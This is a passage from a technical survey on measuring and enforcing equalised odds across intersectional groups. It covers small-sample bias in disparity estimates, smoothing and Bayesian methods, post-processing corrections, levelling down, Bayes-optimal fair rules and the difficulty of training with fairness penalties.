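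Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all the common summaries they examined, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest and the average distance from the mean. They single out the variance between groups because its bias has a simple formula: the expected variance of the observed rates equals the variance of the true rates plus the average squared standard error. An auditor can estimate the average squared standard error and subtract it from the observed variance. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives the same correction, with any negative result set to zero, and traces it to 1954 work by the statistician William Cochran.

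The bootstrap, a standard way to estimate a margin of error, exaggerates the disparity further. It draws new samples from the original sample and recomputes the summary on each, so every new sample contains the original noise plus noise from the resampling. In the example with 32 groups, where the true gap is zero, the largest gap in the new samples would average about 33 points, which is further from zero than the original estimate. Lum and colleagues therefore make two corrections, one for each source of noise. On the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, the uncorrected summaries showed statistically significant disparities between groups, but the corrected variance did not.

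But the variance between groups can be small even when one group is far behind the rest, which is the kind of harm equalised odds is meant to catch. If 31 groups have a TPR of 80% and one has 50%, the true standard deviation between groups is only 5.3 points, slightly less than the noise from 50 people per cell. The standard deviation alone does not show that one group is 30 points behind.

### Two claims that appear to conflict

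Kearns and colleagues write that the number of groups is no great statistical obstacle, because with d attributes one can estimate 2^d quantities to within ε from a dataset whose size is of order d/ε². Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, call it "impossible" to measure intersectional fairness directly from data, but they are estimating something different, so both claims are right.

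Kearns and colleagues need to estimate shares of the whole population, such as the share of all people who belong to a given group, have a negative label and receive a positive prediction. Every row of the dataset helps estimate every share, because a person outside the group counts as a zero. With ten attributes, by a standard calculation, it takes about 53,000 rows to estimate all 1,024 shares to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. With twenty attributes and a million shares, it takes about 88,000.

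To turn a share into an error rate, we divide it by the size of the cell, which also divides the estimation error by that size. For a cell with 0.1% of the population, an error of one percentage point in the share becomes an error of 1,000 points in the rate, so the estimate is worthless. Kearns and colleagues avoid the division by multiplying each group's gap by the group's size, and they say that estimation requires some allowance of this kind.

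Molina and Loiseau look at the worst-treated groups regardless of size. With many attributes, some groups will probably have no members in the sample, and their rates are then undefined. Even if 2,048 cells were equally common, a random sample of 10,000 people would leave more than a dozen of them empty. "Impossible" is too strong for two or three attributes and a large dataset, but Molina and Loiseau have in mind the 10 to 20 attributes on which they say discrimination is typically prohibited. (Their own solution is to derive bounds from each attribute separately.)

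### Smoothing and Bayesian estimates

The simplest remedy for empty and nearly empty cells is to add imaginary people to them. If the classifier approves k of the n people in a cell, the smoothed rate is

(k + a)/(n + 2a)

for some small number a. With a = 1, two approvals out of two become 3/4 instead of 100%, and a cell with nobody in it gets a rate of 1/2. A cell with thousands of people hardly changes. Morina and colleagues prove that the smoothed estimate of the ratio between groups converges to the true value as the data grow, whatever value of a one chooses.

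The choice of a matters a great deal in small samples. Morina and colleagues set a to 0.01 in their audit of an income classifier on the Adult data. With age and gender as the sensitive attributes, the highest FPR was about six times the lowest. When they added race, ε rose to 8.14, which means the highest FPR was about 3,400 times the lowest. A ratio that large most likely comes from a group with no false positives in the sample, whose smoothed rate depends almost entirely on a.

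Their Bayesian method starts from the same idea but also estimates the uncertainty. It gives each group's rate a prior distribution, updates it with the group's data, and draws many possible values for every rate. Each set of draws yields one value of ε, and these values together give an interval for ε. Morina and colleagues tested this on artificial data with six groups, where the true rates of the best-off and worst-off groups differed by a factor of 19. They used 1,000 datasets of each size, and the Bayesian estimate had the smallest average squared error at every size. The bootstrap did slightly worse than plain smoothing on small datasets.

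That test had a large disparity to detect. When there is none, Bayesian estimation still has an upward bias if it treats each group in isolation, because drawing each group's rate separately adds a second layer of noise, as the bootstrap does. In the example with 32 equal groups, the draws would again show an average gap of about 33 points under a weak prior.

Molina and Loiseau raise the opposite worry, that an audit with smoothing will miss the worst-treated group if the sample contains no one from it. Smoothing gives such a group equal probabilities for every outcome, so the group never has the highest or lowest rate and doesn't affect the comparison. They add that when all groups are small, the prior almost entirely determines the lowest rate.

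### Tests that adapt to group size

A fixed threshold treats a ten-point gap the same way whether the group has 10 members or 10,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a significance test of whether the gap between a group and everyone outside it could plausibly be sampling noise.

The procedure first counts positive and negative predictions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses the Wald test, which divides the observed gap by its estimated standard error. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation with a flat prior, draws many possible values of the gap, and reports a violation only if the central 95% of the draws excludes zero.

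The switch matters because the standard error formula fails in small groups. If everyone in a group gets the same prediction, the observed rate is 0% or 100%, so p(1 − p) is zero and the standard error is zero, as if the group's rate were known exactly. One group in the Adult data, girls under 18 whose race the census recorded as "Other", had two members in the test set. The Wald interval for its gap in positive predictions ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for two people. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8. For the 1,522 Black people in the same test set, the two methods agreed to within half a point.

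Ferrara and colleagues also work out when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence. If the classifier refuses 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the test can detect a disadvantage, because the probability of 35 refusals by chance is 0.9^35, or 2.5%. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the smallest detectable disparity for a given group size the "resolution limit of fairness".

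These figures are for demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the same method uses only people with positive labels, so the relevant number is the size of the cell. Ferrara and colleagues found wider intervals as a result. If the overall TPR is 80%, a cell needs about 17 people, all approved, before anyone can conclude that the classifier favours their group.

Statistical tests give more consistent results than thresholds. For one small group in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending among US defendants, a ten-point threshold found a violation in roughly half of 20 random splits of the data, while the test detected no violation in any of them. But failing to detect a violation in a small group is only weak evidence that the classifier treats its members fairly. In very large groups, a gap of a fraction of a point can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

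The procedure tests each group separately at the 5% level, so running it on 160 cells could produce about eight false alarms even if the classifier is perfectly fair. An auditor can compensate by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but this makes real disparities in small cells even harder to detect.

### Borrowing from related groups

Other methods use the data on larger groups to stabilise the estimates for small ones. The simplest version moves each cell's rate towards the average for everyone with the same true label. *MESD* (2026), which measures how stable a model's explanations are across groups, gives the data from a cell of n people a weight of n/(n + λ) and gives the average the remaining weight. If λ is 50, the overall TPR is 80% and a cell of six people has an observed TPR of 50%, the estimate becomes 77%. For a cell of 600 people with the same observed TPR, the estimate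 would be 52%.

Unlike separate Bayesian estimates, moving each group's rate toward the average reduces the upward bias. With 50 people in each of 32 equal groups and λ = 50, every rate moves halfway to the average, so the expected gap falls from 23 points to about 12. However, the method assumes that small groups resemble everybody else. If the classifier really rejects half of the creditworthy people in a small group, the adjusted estimate of 77% hides this.

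Herlihy and colleagues make a weaker assumption. They fit a regression that predicts each group's performance from its attributes, so the estimate for Hispanic women over 80 draws on data about other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The regression also includes a term for every combination of attributes, so it can reproduce the raw rates exactly if the data support them. A penalty on large coefficients keeps it from doing so based on only a few cases. On two public datasets and several partly artificial ones, the regression was considerably more accurate than computing each group's rate separately, especially for small groups. It also outperformed methods that shrink every group's estimate towards a single constant.

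The accuracy comes from assuming that groups with an attribute in common have similar error rates. This assumption works well when the effects of the attributes roughly add up, as with the first of the two lenders compared earlier, and is least reliable for disadvantages that arise only from a combination of attributes. Such an effect will show up in the estimate for a large enough cell despite the penalty, but in a cell of six people the regression will treat most of it as noise.

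### The intersectionality problem as a dilemma

Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that these difficulties are partly moral. They calculate that a European audit could face 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, even without age. If auditors compare observed rates across so many small groups, the results become meaningless, since accuracy in a group of one person is either 0% or 100%. If they relax the fairness requirement for small groups to make estimation possible, they lower the standard for the minorities that the requirement should protect.

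Himmelreich and colleagues propose three conditions that a solution should meet. The standard must not be lower for disadvantaged groups, the measure must apply one idea of fairness consistently, and the measure must not reward developers for collecting less data or for making predictions they know to be wrong. In their view, weighting gaps by group size fails the first condition and probably the third. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted gap is 0.7 points, which is within a limit of one point. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 2%, the weighted gap becomes 1.4 points and the same model exceeds the limit.

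Their own proposal is to drop equality as the goal and check whether the model performs well enough for everyone. For each group, they compute a lower and an upper limit, 1.64 standard errors below and above the observed performance. The "pessimist's" measure is the lowest of the lower limits, a level that the model very probably reaches in every group. The "optimist's" measure is the lowest of the upper limits, the highest such level that the data don't rule out.

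Himmelreich and colleagues use accuracy in their examples, but the measures work equally well with TPR. Suppose 10,000 people in a large group have a TPR of 80%, and ten people in a small group have a TPR of 70%. The pessimist's measure is 46% and the optimist's is 81%, a wide gap that reflects how little data there is on the small group. If the auditor then finds 1,000 people from the small group and their TPR is still 70%, the measures become 68% and 72%. The extra data improved the pessimist's measure but worsened the optimist's, and Himmelreich and colleagues concede that the optimist's measure may therefore discourage data collection. In their experiments on benchmark datasets, both measures tended to rise with more data, at least partly because the models were retrained each time and made better predictions.

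They present the two measures as illustrations, and the formulas need correcting before use. Both use the standard error that fails at rates of 0% and 100%, so a group consisting of one wrongly refused person would reduce both measures to zero. Ferrara and colleagues criticise the proposal for offering no alternative for small samples. A Bayesian interval would be an obvious replacement.

Setting a minimum rate for every group is also a different goal from equalised odds. To cover both kinds of error, an auditor would need one minimum for the TPR and another for the share of people with negative labels whom the classifier correctly refuses. Even then, groups' rates could differ widely above those minimums. For example, a lender with a TPR of 99% for men and 75% for women would meet a minimum of 70% despite the 24-point gap.

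## Can a trained model be corrected for every intersection afterwards?

A lender who finds unequal error rates may not want to retrain the model, or may have bought it from another company. Hardt and colleagues designed a correction for this situation that leaves the model unchanged and overrules some of its decisions at random. It extends to any number of groups, and the calculation stays easy. But under exact equality, if the model predicts poorly for one intersection, the correction can reduce accuracy for everyone else.

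### Overruling decisions at random

For each group, the lender chooses two probabilities. An applicant whom the classifier approves gets the loan with probability p, and an applicant whom it refuses gets the loan with probability q. With p = 1 and q = 0, every decision stands. The group's new rates are

new TPR = p × TPR + q × (1 − TPR),

new FPR = p × FPR + q × (1 − FPR).

The old rates are known numbers, so the new rates and the expected number of errors are linear in p and q. Minimising errors while keeping the new rates equal across groups is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves exactly and fast. Hardt and colleagues set it out for two groups, with four variables, and note that the argument extends to attributes with more values. For K groups there are 2K variables, each between 0 and 1, and the 2(K − 1) equalities counted earlier. The lender with 80 intersections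 has 160 variables and 158 equalities. The two remaining degrees of freedom are the common FPR and TPR, which together determine p and q in every group where the classifier does better or worse than chance.

The lender can find the probabilities from the true labels, the predictions and the attributes alone. It must also know each new applicant's attributes to apply the probabilities.

### The overlap of the achievable regions

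Each group is a point on a graph with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. By varying p and q, the lender can move the group anywhere inside a parallelogram with four corners:

- (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone;
- (1, 1), where it approves everyone;
- (FPR, TPR), where it keeps every decision;
- (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR), where it reverses every decision.

Equalised odds requires all groups to share one point, which must lie inside all K parallelograms. Adding a group can shrink the overlap of the parallelograms but never enlarge it.

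The geometry is similar when the model produces a score and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from the top of the scale to the bottom moves a group from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The closer the curve comes to the top left corner, the better the score separates people who would repay from people who would default. The lender can also reach points below the curve by approving everyone above one cut-off, refusing everyone below a lower one, and drawing lots for the people in between. The common point has to lie on or below every group's curve (after mixing has filled in any dents). Hardt and colleagues conclude that the best curve available under equalised odds is the lowest of the groups' curves at each FPR. Equal opportunity requires only that the groups have the same true positive rate, so one cut-off per group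 is enough, without drawing lots.

### Four groups and one common point

Suppose four intersections are equally large, and half the people in each have positive labels. The table gives the original rates and the linear program's solution.

| Group | FPR | TPR | Error before | Approved applicants who stay approved (p) | Refused applicants who become approved (q) | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
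| 1 | 10% | 80% | 15% | 68.6% | 25.7% | 35% |
| 2 | 15% | 75% | 20% | 72.5% | 22.5% | 35% |
| 3 | 20% | 70% | 25% | 78.0% | 18.0% | 35% |
| 4 | 30% | 60% | 35% | 100% | 0% | 35% |

Group 4's parallelogram lies inside each of the other three, so it is the overlap of all four. Group 4 is already at the point in it with the fewest errors, where the FPR is 30% and the TPR is 60%. Moving the other three groups to that point raises the average error from 23.75% to 35%.

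With 1,000 people in each group, the lender approves 450 per group before and after the correction. But in group 1, the number of those 450 who would repay falls from 400 to 300. Across groups 1 to 3, the lender refuses 225 more people who would repay and approves 225 more who would default, while nothing changes for group 4.

In the credit score data of Hardt and colleagues, matching every group to the one with the least accurate scores made lending more conservative, so creditworthy people in all four racial groups found it slightly harder to get a loan.

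Making the worst-served group smaller doesn't help. If group 4 held only 1% of the applicants and the others 33% each, the average error would be 20.2% before correction and still 35% afterwards. This matters for intersections because a long list of small groups is likely to include at least one that the model predicts badly.

Allowing some difference between the groups' rates recovers much of the loss. The next table shows the lowest average error for the four equal groups when their TPRs and FPRs may each differ by up to the same given amount.

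| Largest gap allowed | Average error |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 23.75% |
| 15 points | 25% |
| 10 points | 27.5% |
| 5 points | 31.25% |
| 0 points | 35% |

Reducing the gap from 20 points to 10 adds 3.75 points of error, and removing the remaining 10 adds another 7.5. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) prove in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that, for a broad family of fairness measures, each equal reduction in disparity adds more error than the one before. Dropping the FPR requirement also lowers the error. Under equal opportunity, the best common TPR for the four groups is 70%, with an average error of 26.3%, although group 4's FPR rises to 47.5%.

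### When a finer division helps

If the lender treated the four groups as one, there would be nothing to correct and the error would stay at 23.75%. Dividing people more finely does not necessarily make the correction worse, because the lender also learns more about where the classifier goes wrong.

If a classifier is always right in one half of a group and always wrong in the other, and each half has equal numbers of positive and negative labels, the group as a whole has a TPR and an FPR of 50%. Its parallelogram collapses onto the diagonal, where TPR equals FPR and decisions are no better than coin flips, so a lender who corrects the group as a whole is left with an error of 50%. Correcting the halves separately lets the lender keep every decision in the first half and reverse every decision in the second, which gives both halves a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%.

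A classifier that is always wrong about an intersection would be very unusual. A score that is too low for one half of a group is more plausible, and separate cut-offs can correct it. In a small intersection, however, sampling noise may make it look as if decisions should be reversed, and reversing them would then harm the people in it.

### Levelling down

Correcting the four groups adds 450 errors per 4,000 people and helps nobody in the group that the classifier serves worst. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness methods reach equality in this way, and demonstrates it with the open-source toolkits Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In one of its examples, a cancer screening model misses more cancers in one group than in others. A developer can equalise the rates by making the model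 miss more cancers in the other groups, which benefits no patient.

Equalising the FPR and TPR across groups can make every group worse off. Suppose one group has an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 50%, and another has an FPR of 40% and a TPR of 90%. If each group has equal numbers of positive and negative labels, their overall error rates are 27.5% and 25%. Neither group's point lies inside the other's parallelogram. The best point in the overlap of the two parallelograms has an FPR of 27.5% and a TPR of 61.8%, which raises both groups' error rates to 32.8%.

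Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds because it gives the decision maker an incentive to improve predictions. It shifts the burden of poor predictions from the badly served group to the decision maker, who can respond by collecting better data. In the earlier case where group 4 makes up 1% of applicants, improving its predictions to the level of group 3 would lower the lender's average error by only 0.1 percentage points without a fairness requirement, which may not be worth the expense. Under equalised odds, the same improvement would lower the average error by ten percentage points, from 35% to 25%.

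This defence is more convincing for lending than for medicine, where patients suffer most of the harm from a missed cancer. It also fits poorly with their own advice to use the correction only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option, because by then developers cannot respond to the incentive. The requirement has to influence developers earlier, while they can still improve the model to avoid the losses from correcting it.

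Political philosophy offers other replies to the objection, which seems to assume that an outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, challenges that kind of principle. An egalitarian who rejects it can hold that equal error rates are an improvement in one respect and still judge the corrected classifier to be worse overall. This reply defends the value of equality, but it doesn't justify the 450 errors. O’Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that the scope of egalitarian principles depends on the different ways inequality can be bad. For a classifier, that would mean asking what harm the unequal rates do. If they mark one group as inferior, worse decisions for everyone else might remove some of the harm, but if the harm is that creditworthy people in group 4 can't get loans, the correction doesn't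 reduce it. Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to require a minimum rate for every group, as Himmelreich and colleagues do with their performance floors.

People who accept equalised odds as a goal may still object to how the correction achieves it. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) examines the moral implications of the correction's two methods, group-specific cut-offs and random decisions. In group 1, the lender refuses a random 31% of the applicants whom the classifier approved. Two people with identical records and attributes can therefore get different answers, and the lender cannot give the refused applicant a reason that relates to them.

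### A fair classifier that the correction can't find

The correction can also fail even when a fair and accurate classifier exists. Woodworth and colleagues prove this with an example that has one feature and one attribute. Suppose half of all applicants would repay. An applicant's group matches the label 95% of the time, so almost everyone in one group would repay and almost everyone in the other would default. The applicant's credit record, good or bad, matches the label 90% of the time, whatever the group.

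A classifier trained only for accuracy uses the group and ignores the record, because the group is slightly more reliable. Its error is 5%. It approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so both parallelograms collapse onto the diagonal, and the corrected classifier has an error of 50%. A classifier that used only the record would satisfy equalised odds with an error of 10%, because its TPR would be 90% and its FPR 10% in both groups. In the general version, the fair classifier's error can be arbitrarily close to zero while the corrected classifier's error stays at 50%.

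The correction fails because training discarded the record, and the lender can't recover it from the prediction and the group. If the lender had kept the exact probability of repayment, it could approve exactly the people with good records by using a cut-off of 80% in the favoured group and 20% in the other. In the favoured group, the probability is 99.4% with a good record and 67.9% with a bad one. In the other group, it is 32.1% with a good record and 0.6% with a bad one.

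This agrees with a theorem of Hardt and colleagues that correcting the exact probability of a positive label gives the best possible equalised odds classifier. For an imperfect score and two groups, they limit the extra loss to about 2.8 times the score's largest error in any cell, measured as a difference in the share of people above a cut-off. An error of ten percentage points in one cell therefore raises the limit to about 28 points. Real models are also often too simple to represent the exact probability. Woodworth and colleagues show that a linear model restricted to few features again relies on the group instead of the record, and the correction fails as before.

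More groups make a collapse more likely, because one collapsed parallelogram is enough. If a classifier refuses every Black woman, the region for Black women is the diagonal, and exact equality then reduces every other group to chance as well. This can happen by accident in a small sample, where six refusals in a cell of six people have the same effect on the linear program even if the classifier approves many such people in the wider population. A lender correcting dozens of intersections therefore needs a tolerance, smoothed rates or both.

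Woodworth and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. The developer trains a classifier under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then uses the other half to correct the remaining gaps in TPR and FPR. They prove for two groups that if these gaps are at most α after training, exact correction adds at most α to the error. For example, a classifier with gaps of up to five percentage points would lose at most five points of accuracy. However, the constrained training in the first step is computationally hard.

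### The best possible rule for several attributes

A Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest expected error that anyone could achieve with full knowledge of the population. Without a fairness requirement, it approves a person with features x when η(x), the probability of a positive label given those features, exceeds a threshold c. If both kinds of error are equally costly, c is 1/2. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, derive the corresponding rule when every intersection's rate must stay within a tolerance of the overall rate. It approves a person when

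η(x) > c + Σ w(cell) × P(cell | x) / P(cell).

For equalised odds, the sum runs over all the cells, two for each intersection. P(cell | x) is the probability that a person with these features belongs to the cell, and P(cell) is the cell's share of the population. Their ratio measures how typical the person's features are of the cell. The weights w depend on the fairness limits, and a negative weight lowers the threshold for people who resemble members of that cell. For each true label, the weights add up to zero across the groups, so a lower threshold for some people always comes with a higher one for others. (In the printed formula for equalised odds, the terms for negative labels contain a second division by P(cell), which is a slip.)

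Consider equal opportunity with two groups, G and H. Creditworthy members of each make up a quarter of the population, and the weights are −0.02 for G and +0.02 for H. One applicant's job and address imply a 40% chance of being a creditworthy member of G and an 8% chance of being a creditworthy member of H. This applicant has a 48% chance of repaying and faces a threshold of

0.5 − 0.02 × (0.40/0.25) + 0.02 × (0.08/0.25) = 0.474,

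so the lender approves the loan. For an applicant with the two chances reversed, the threshold is 0.526, and the lender refuses, although the chance of repaying is also 48%.

The rule doesn't require applicants to state their group, so it works where the law forbids using sensitive attributes in decisions or where applicants don't disclose them. However, it favours people who resemble a group, whether or not they belong to it. For example, a member of H with a job and address typical of G gets the lower threshold.

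The developer still needs training data that record attributes and labels for the same people. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, address the case where no such data exist, as with a public set of chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia but not for age, sex or race. They predict a two-valued attribute with a second model and calculate the largest gap in error rates that could exist between the true groups, given the data. Equalising rates across the predicted groups minimises this worst case only if the second model makes its two kinds of mistake equally often. Otherwise, the best correction leaves a gap between the predicted groups, whose size can be calculated. Mistakes accumulate with several attributes, so three independent predictions that are each right 95% of the time place only 86% of people in the correct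 intersection.

When the lender does know an applicant's attributes, the probabilities for all other groups are zero, and the rule of Yang and colleagues reduces to one threshold per group. The rule still allows the random decisions that exact equalised odds can require. In the four-group example, group 1 needs them because the common point lies below its ROC curve, and a single threshold can reach only points on the curve. For such a group, the two sides of the inequality become equal for every member, so all of them are exactly on the threshold. The theorem permits any probability of approval there, and the lender still has to work out which probabilities equalise the rates. Zeng and colleagues likewise find that the optimal classifier needs careful randomisation when a substantial share of people fall exactly on the threshold.

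Yang and colleagues turned their formula into two methods. One estimates the probabilities and plugs them into the rule after training, while the other retrains the classifier with a different penalty for misclassifying each person. They tested both on the Adult income data and on COMPAS, treating sex and race as two-valued attributes, which gives at most four intersections. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, their methods balanced accuracy and fairness better than two established methods in most comparisons, especially when the classifier couldn't use the attributes. Retraining often did better than the plug-in method, most clearly on COMPAS, which has only 5,278 people. On Adult, the methods reduced the largest difference between a group's FPR and the overall FPR from 5.8 points to below one point, while accuracy fell from 87.2% to about 86.1%.

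These results are encouraging for TPR and FPR taken separately, but the experiments didn't include equalised odds itself or more than four groups. One obstacle to extending them is finding the weights. Yang and colleagues searched a grid of values for one multiplier per group. With 21 values per multiplier, four groups require about 194,000 combinations. Equalised odds needs two multipliers per group, which would raise the number to about 38 billion. Yang and colleagues mention optimisation methods that avoid such a search.

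Small cells are a harder problem, since the formula divides by the cell's share of the population. If a cell holds 0.1% of people, estimating someone's chance of belonging to it as 0.3% instead of 0.2% raises the ratio from 2 to 3. The optimality theorem assumes exact probabilities, so a classifier built from estimates can exceed the tolerance. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, criticise the plug-in rule of Zeng and colleagues for lacking a guarantee about the population. Their method chooses cut-offs from the ranked scores in a sample, so that the FPR and the gap in TPR both stay within set limits with high probability. They prove this for equal opportunity with two groups.

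## How is the training loss built, and why is it hard to optimise?

A correction after training can only use what the model has kept, as Woodworth and colleagues showed with the discarded credit record. The alternative is to make equalised odds part of training. In its exact form, the task is to choose the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, so as to

minimise error(θ), subject to TPR(a) = TPR(1) and FPR(a) = FPR(1) for a = 2, …, K.

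These are the 2(K − 1) equalities counted earlier, or 158 for the lender with 80 intersections. No standard training method can handle them directly, so developers replace them with smoother substitutes. The choice of substitute affects which groups benefit.

### From counts to a penalty

Most models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter a little in the direction that lowers a loss. A TPR is a count of approvals divided by a fixed number. A tiny change in a parameter usually moves nobody's score across the cut-off, so the count stays the same and the TPR's gradient is zero.

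The usual remedy is a surrogate, a smooth function that replaces the count. The simplest one uses the predicted probability pᵢ that the model assigns to each person:

soft TPR(a) = average of pᵢ over people in group a with Y = 1,

soft FPR(a) = average of pᵢ over people in group a with Y = 0.

If three creditworthy applicants have predicted probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the counted TPR at a cut-off of 0.5 is 67% and the soft TPR is 60%. Changing any one of the probabilities changes the soft TPR, so it has a useful gradient.

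The next step is to measure each group's gap from the overall soft rate and add the gaps to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + s × Σₐ [(soft TPR(a) − soft TPR)² + (soft FPR(a) − soft FPR)²].

The strength s sets how heavily the loss penalises unfairness. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* uses a penalty of this form, adapted to demographic parity, as a baseline.

Instead of simply adding the squared gaps, a developer could weight the squares by group size, penalise only the largest gap, or use a smooth maximum such as (1/β) × log Σₐ exp(β × |gapₐ|), which approaches the largest gap as β grows. The table compares these choices for 1,000 people with positive labels, whose overall soft TPR is 80%. The lower rows show how each penalty divides its pressure among the groups, where pressure means how fast the penalty changes with a group's soft TPR while the overall rate stays fixed.

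| | Group P | Group Q | Group R | Group S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with positive labels | 500 | 300 | 180 | 20 |
| Soft TPR | 84% | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Gap in points | +4 | −2 | −6 | −16 |
| Pressure, sum of squares | 14% | 7% | 21% | 57% |
| Pressure, squares weighted by size | 50% | 15% | 27% | 8% |
| Pressure, largest gap only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Pressure, smooth maximum (β = 25) | 4% | 3% | 7% | 86% |

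With the plain sum of squares, more than half of the pressure falls on 20 people, each of whom counts 100 times as much as a member of group P. This is desirable if the 16-point gap is real, but a gap that large could be sampling noise in a group of 20. Weighting by size makes the penalty more stable but leaves group S with only 8% of the pressure, which is the usual objection to size weights.

The maximum has a different drawback. Once group S has caught up to within six points, the penalty switches entirely to group R, and training can then alternate between the two groups. A smooth maximum makes the switch gradual but adds another setting to choose.

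### Gaps that cancel

It is tempting to save a term by adding the TPR gap and the FPR gap together. A common measure, the average odds difference, does this:

½ × [(TPR of group 1 − TPR of group 2) + (FPR of group 1 − FPR of group 2)].

In the correction example, the best-served group has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, while the worst-served group has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 30%. The TPR gap is +0.2 and the FPR gap is −0.2, so their average is zero, even though the classifier makes mistakes more than twice as often in the worst-served group.

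When a model predicts less well for a group, the TPR falls and the FPR rises, so the two gaps should have opposite signs and cancel when averaged. The measure therefore misses one of the most common ways of violating equalised odds. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) takes the absolute value only after averaging, which does not prevent the cancellation. A penalty has to square each gap, or take its absolute value, before adding.

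### Why the constraints are not convex

An optimisation problem is convex if the acceptable solutions form a region without dents or holes and the loss has no local minima worse than the global minimum. Gradient descent then finds the best solution. Equal-rate constraints make the problem non-convex because they leave dents or holes in the region of acceptable solutions.

Averaging the parameters of two fair classifiers can produce an unfair one. For example, a lender might approve everyone with a score above t, where creditworthy people all score 0.6 in group G and 0.4 in group H. The TPRs are equal at t = 0, when everyone gets a loan, and at t = 1, when nobody does. At the average of these thresholds, t = 0.5, the TPR is 100% for G and zero for H, which is the largest gap possible.

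Both fair classifiers in this example are useless. Any model that gives everyone the same prediction has equal rates in every group, so it reduces the penalty to zero. If s is too large, training can end at such a model.

### Hard even with one binary attribute

Woodworth and colleagues prove that the problem can be hard even with only two groups, defined by a single two-valued attribute. They consider linear models trained with the hinge loss, a convex substitute for the number of errors. Training these models is easy without a fairness requirement. With one, the task is to find a classifier whose TPR gap and FPR gap are both at most α and whose hinge loss is within ε of the best fair linear model's. For α and ε below 1/8, this takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the classifier doesn't have to be linear.

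The theorem rests on the assumption that no fast method can refute certain random K-XOR formulas. A K-XOR formula is a list of equations, each specifying whether the sum of K yes-or-no variables is odd or even. Refuting a formula means certifying that no choice of values satisfies nearly all of its equations.

The proof reduces a known hard problem to training a fair classifier. It assumes that, for certain data, no fast algorithm can find a classifier noticeably better than a coin flip, even if a good linear one exists. These data become one group. The second group contains only two kinds of people, who are easy to classify, and their proportions are chosen so that a low overall loss requires high accuracy on this group. The equal-rates constraint then forces the classifier to do reasonably well on the first group too. If the best linear classifier for the hard data has an error below 10%,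 the fair classifier would have an error below about 46% on them. That is only slightly better than chance, but it contradicts the assumption.

This is a statement about the worst case, and real loan data may be much easier. Still, it rules out a general method that is always fast and always close to the best fair model. The hinge loss had made an intractable problem tractable, and the fairness constraint undoes that gain. (Woodworth and colleagues respond by weakening the criterion to a condition on correlations, one of the simpler targets discussed later.)

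### Equal soft rates, unequal decisions

Suppose every creditworthy member of group G has a predicted probability of 0.6, while half the creditworthy members of group H have 0.8 and half have 0.4. Both soft TPRs are 60%, so the penalty is zero. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves all the creditworthy members of G and only half of those in H.

Steeper surrogates approximate the count more closely. *APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) uses two of them. One is the curve ½ + ½ × tanh(5(p − 0.5)), and the other is a ramp that rises linearly from 0 to 1 within a band of half-width γ around the cut-off.

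| Surrogate | Soft TPR of G | Soft TPR of H | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| tanh curve | 73% | 61% | 12 points |
| Ramp, γ = 0.05 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| Actual decisions | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

The ramp measures the gap perfectly here, but training can't use it to reduce the gap, because nobody's probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and so every gradient is zero. Surrogates were supposed to solve this problem. Widening the band restores the gradient, but the ramp then no longer measures the gap accurately. At γ = 0.5, the ramp is the predicted probability again. Mondal and colleagues introduce the ramp because the gradient of the tanh curve fades far from the cut-off, but the ramp's gradient is exactly zero outside its band.

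According to Mondal and colleagues, Lohaus and co-authors showed in 2020 that models can satisfy relaxed constraints and still violate the real ones. Lohaus's method gives stronger guarantees but takes much more computation. The soft rates are exact when the lender approves each person at random with probability pᵢ. Few lenders would want to do that, so a developer who trains on soft rates needs to check the counted rates afterwards.

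### Gradients that conflict

A step that improves one objective can worsen another. In a model with two parameters, for example, the gradient of the prediction loss might be (1, 0) and the gradient of the fairness penalty (−1.8, 2.4). Their sum is (−0.8, 2.4). A small step against this sum lowers the penalty but raises the prediction loss, because the penalty's gradient is longer and partly opposes the prediction loss's gradient.

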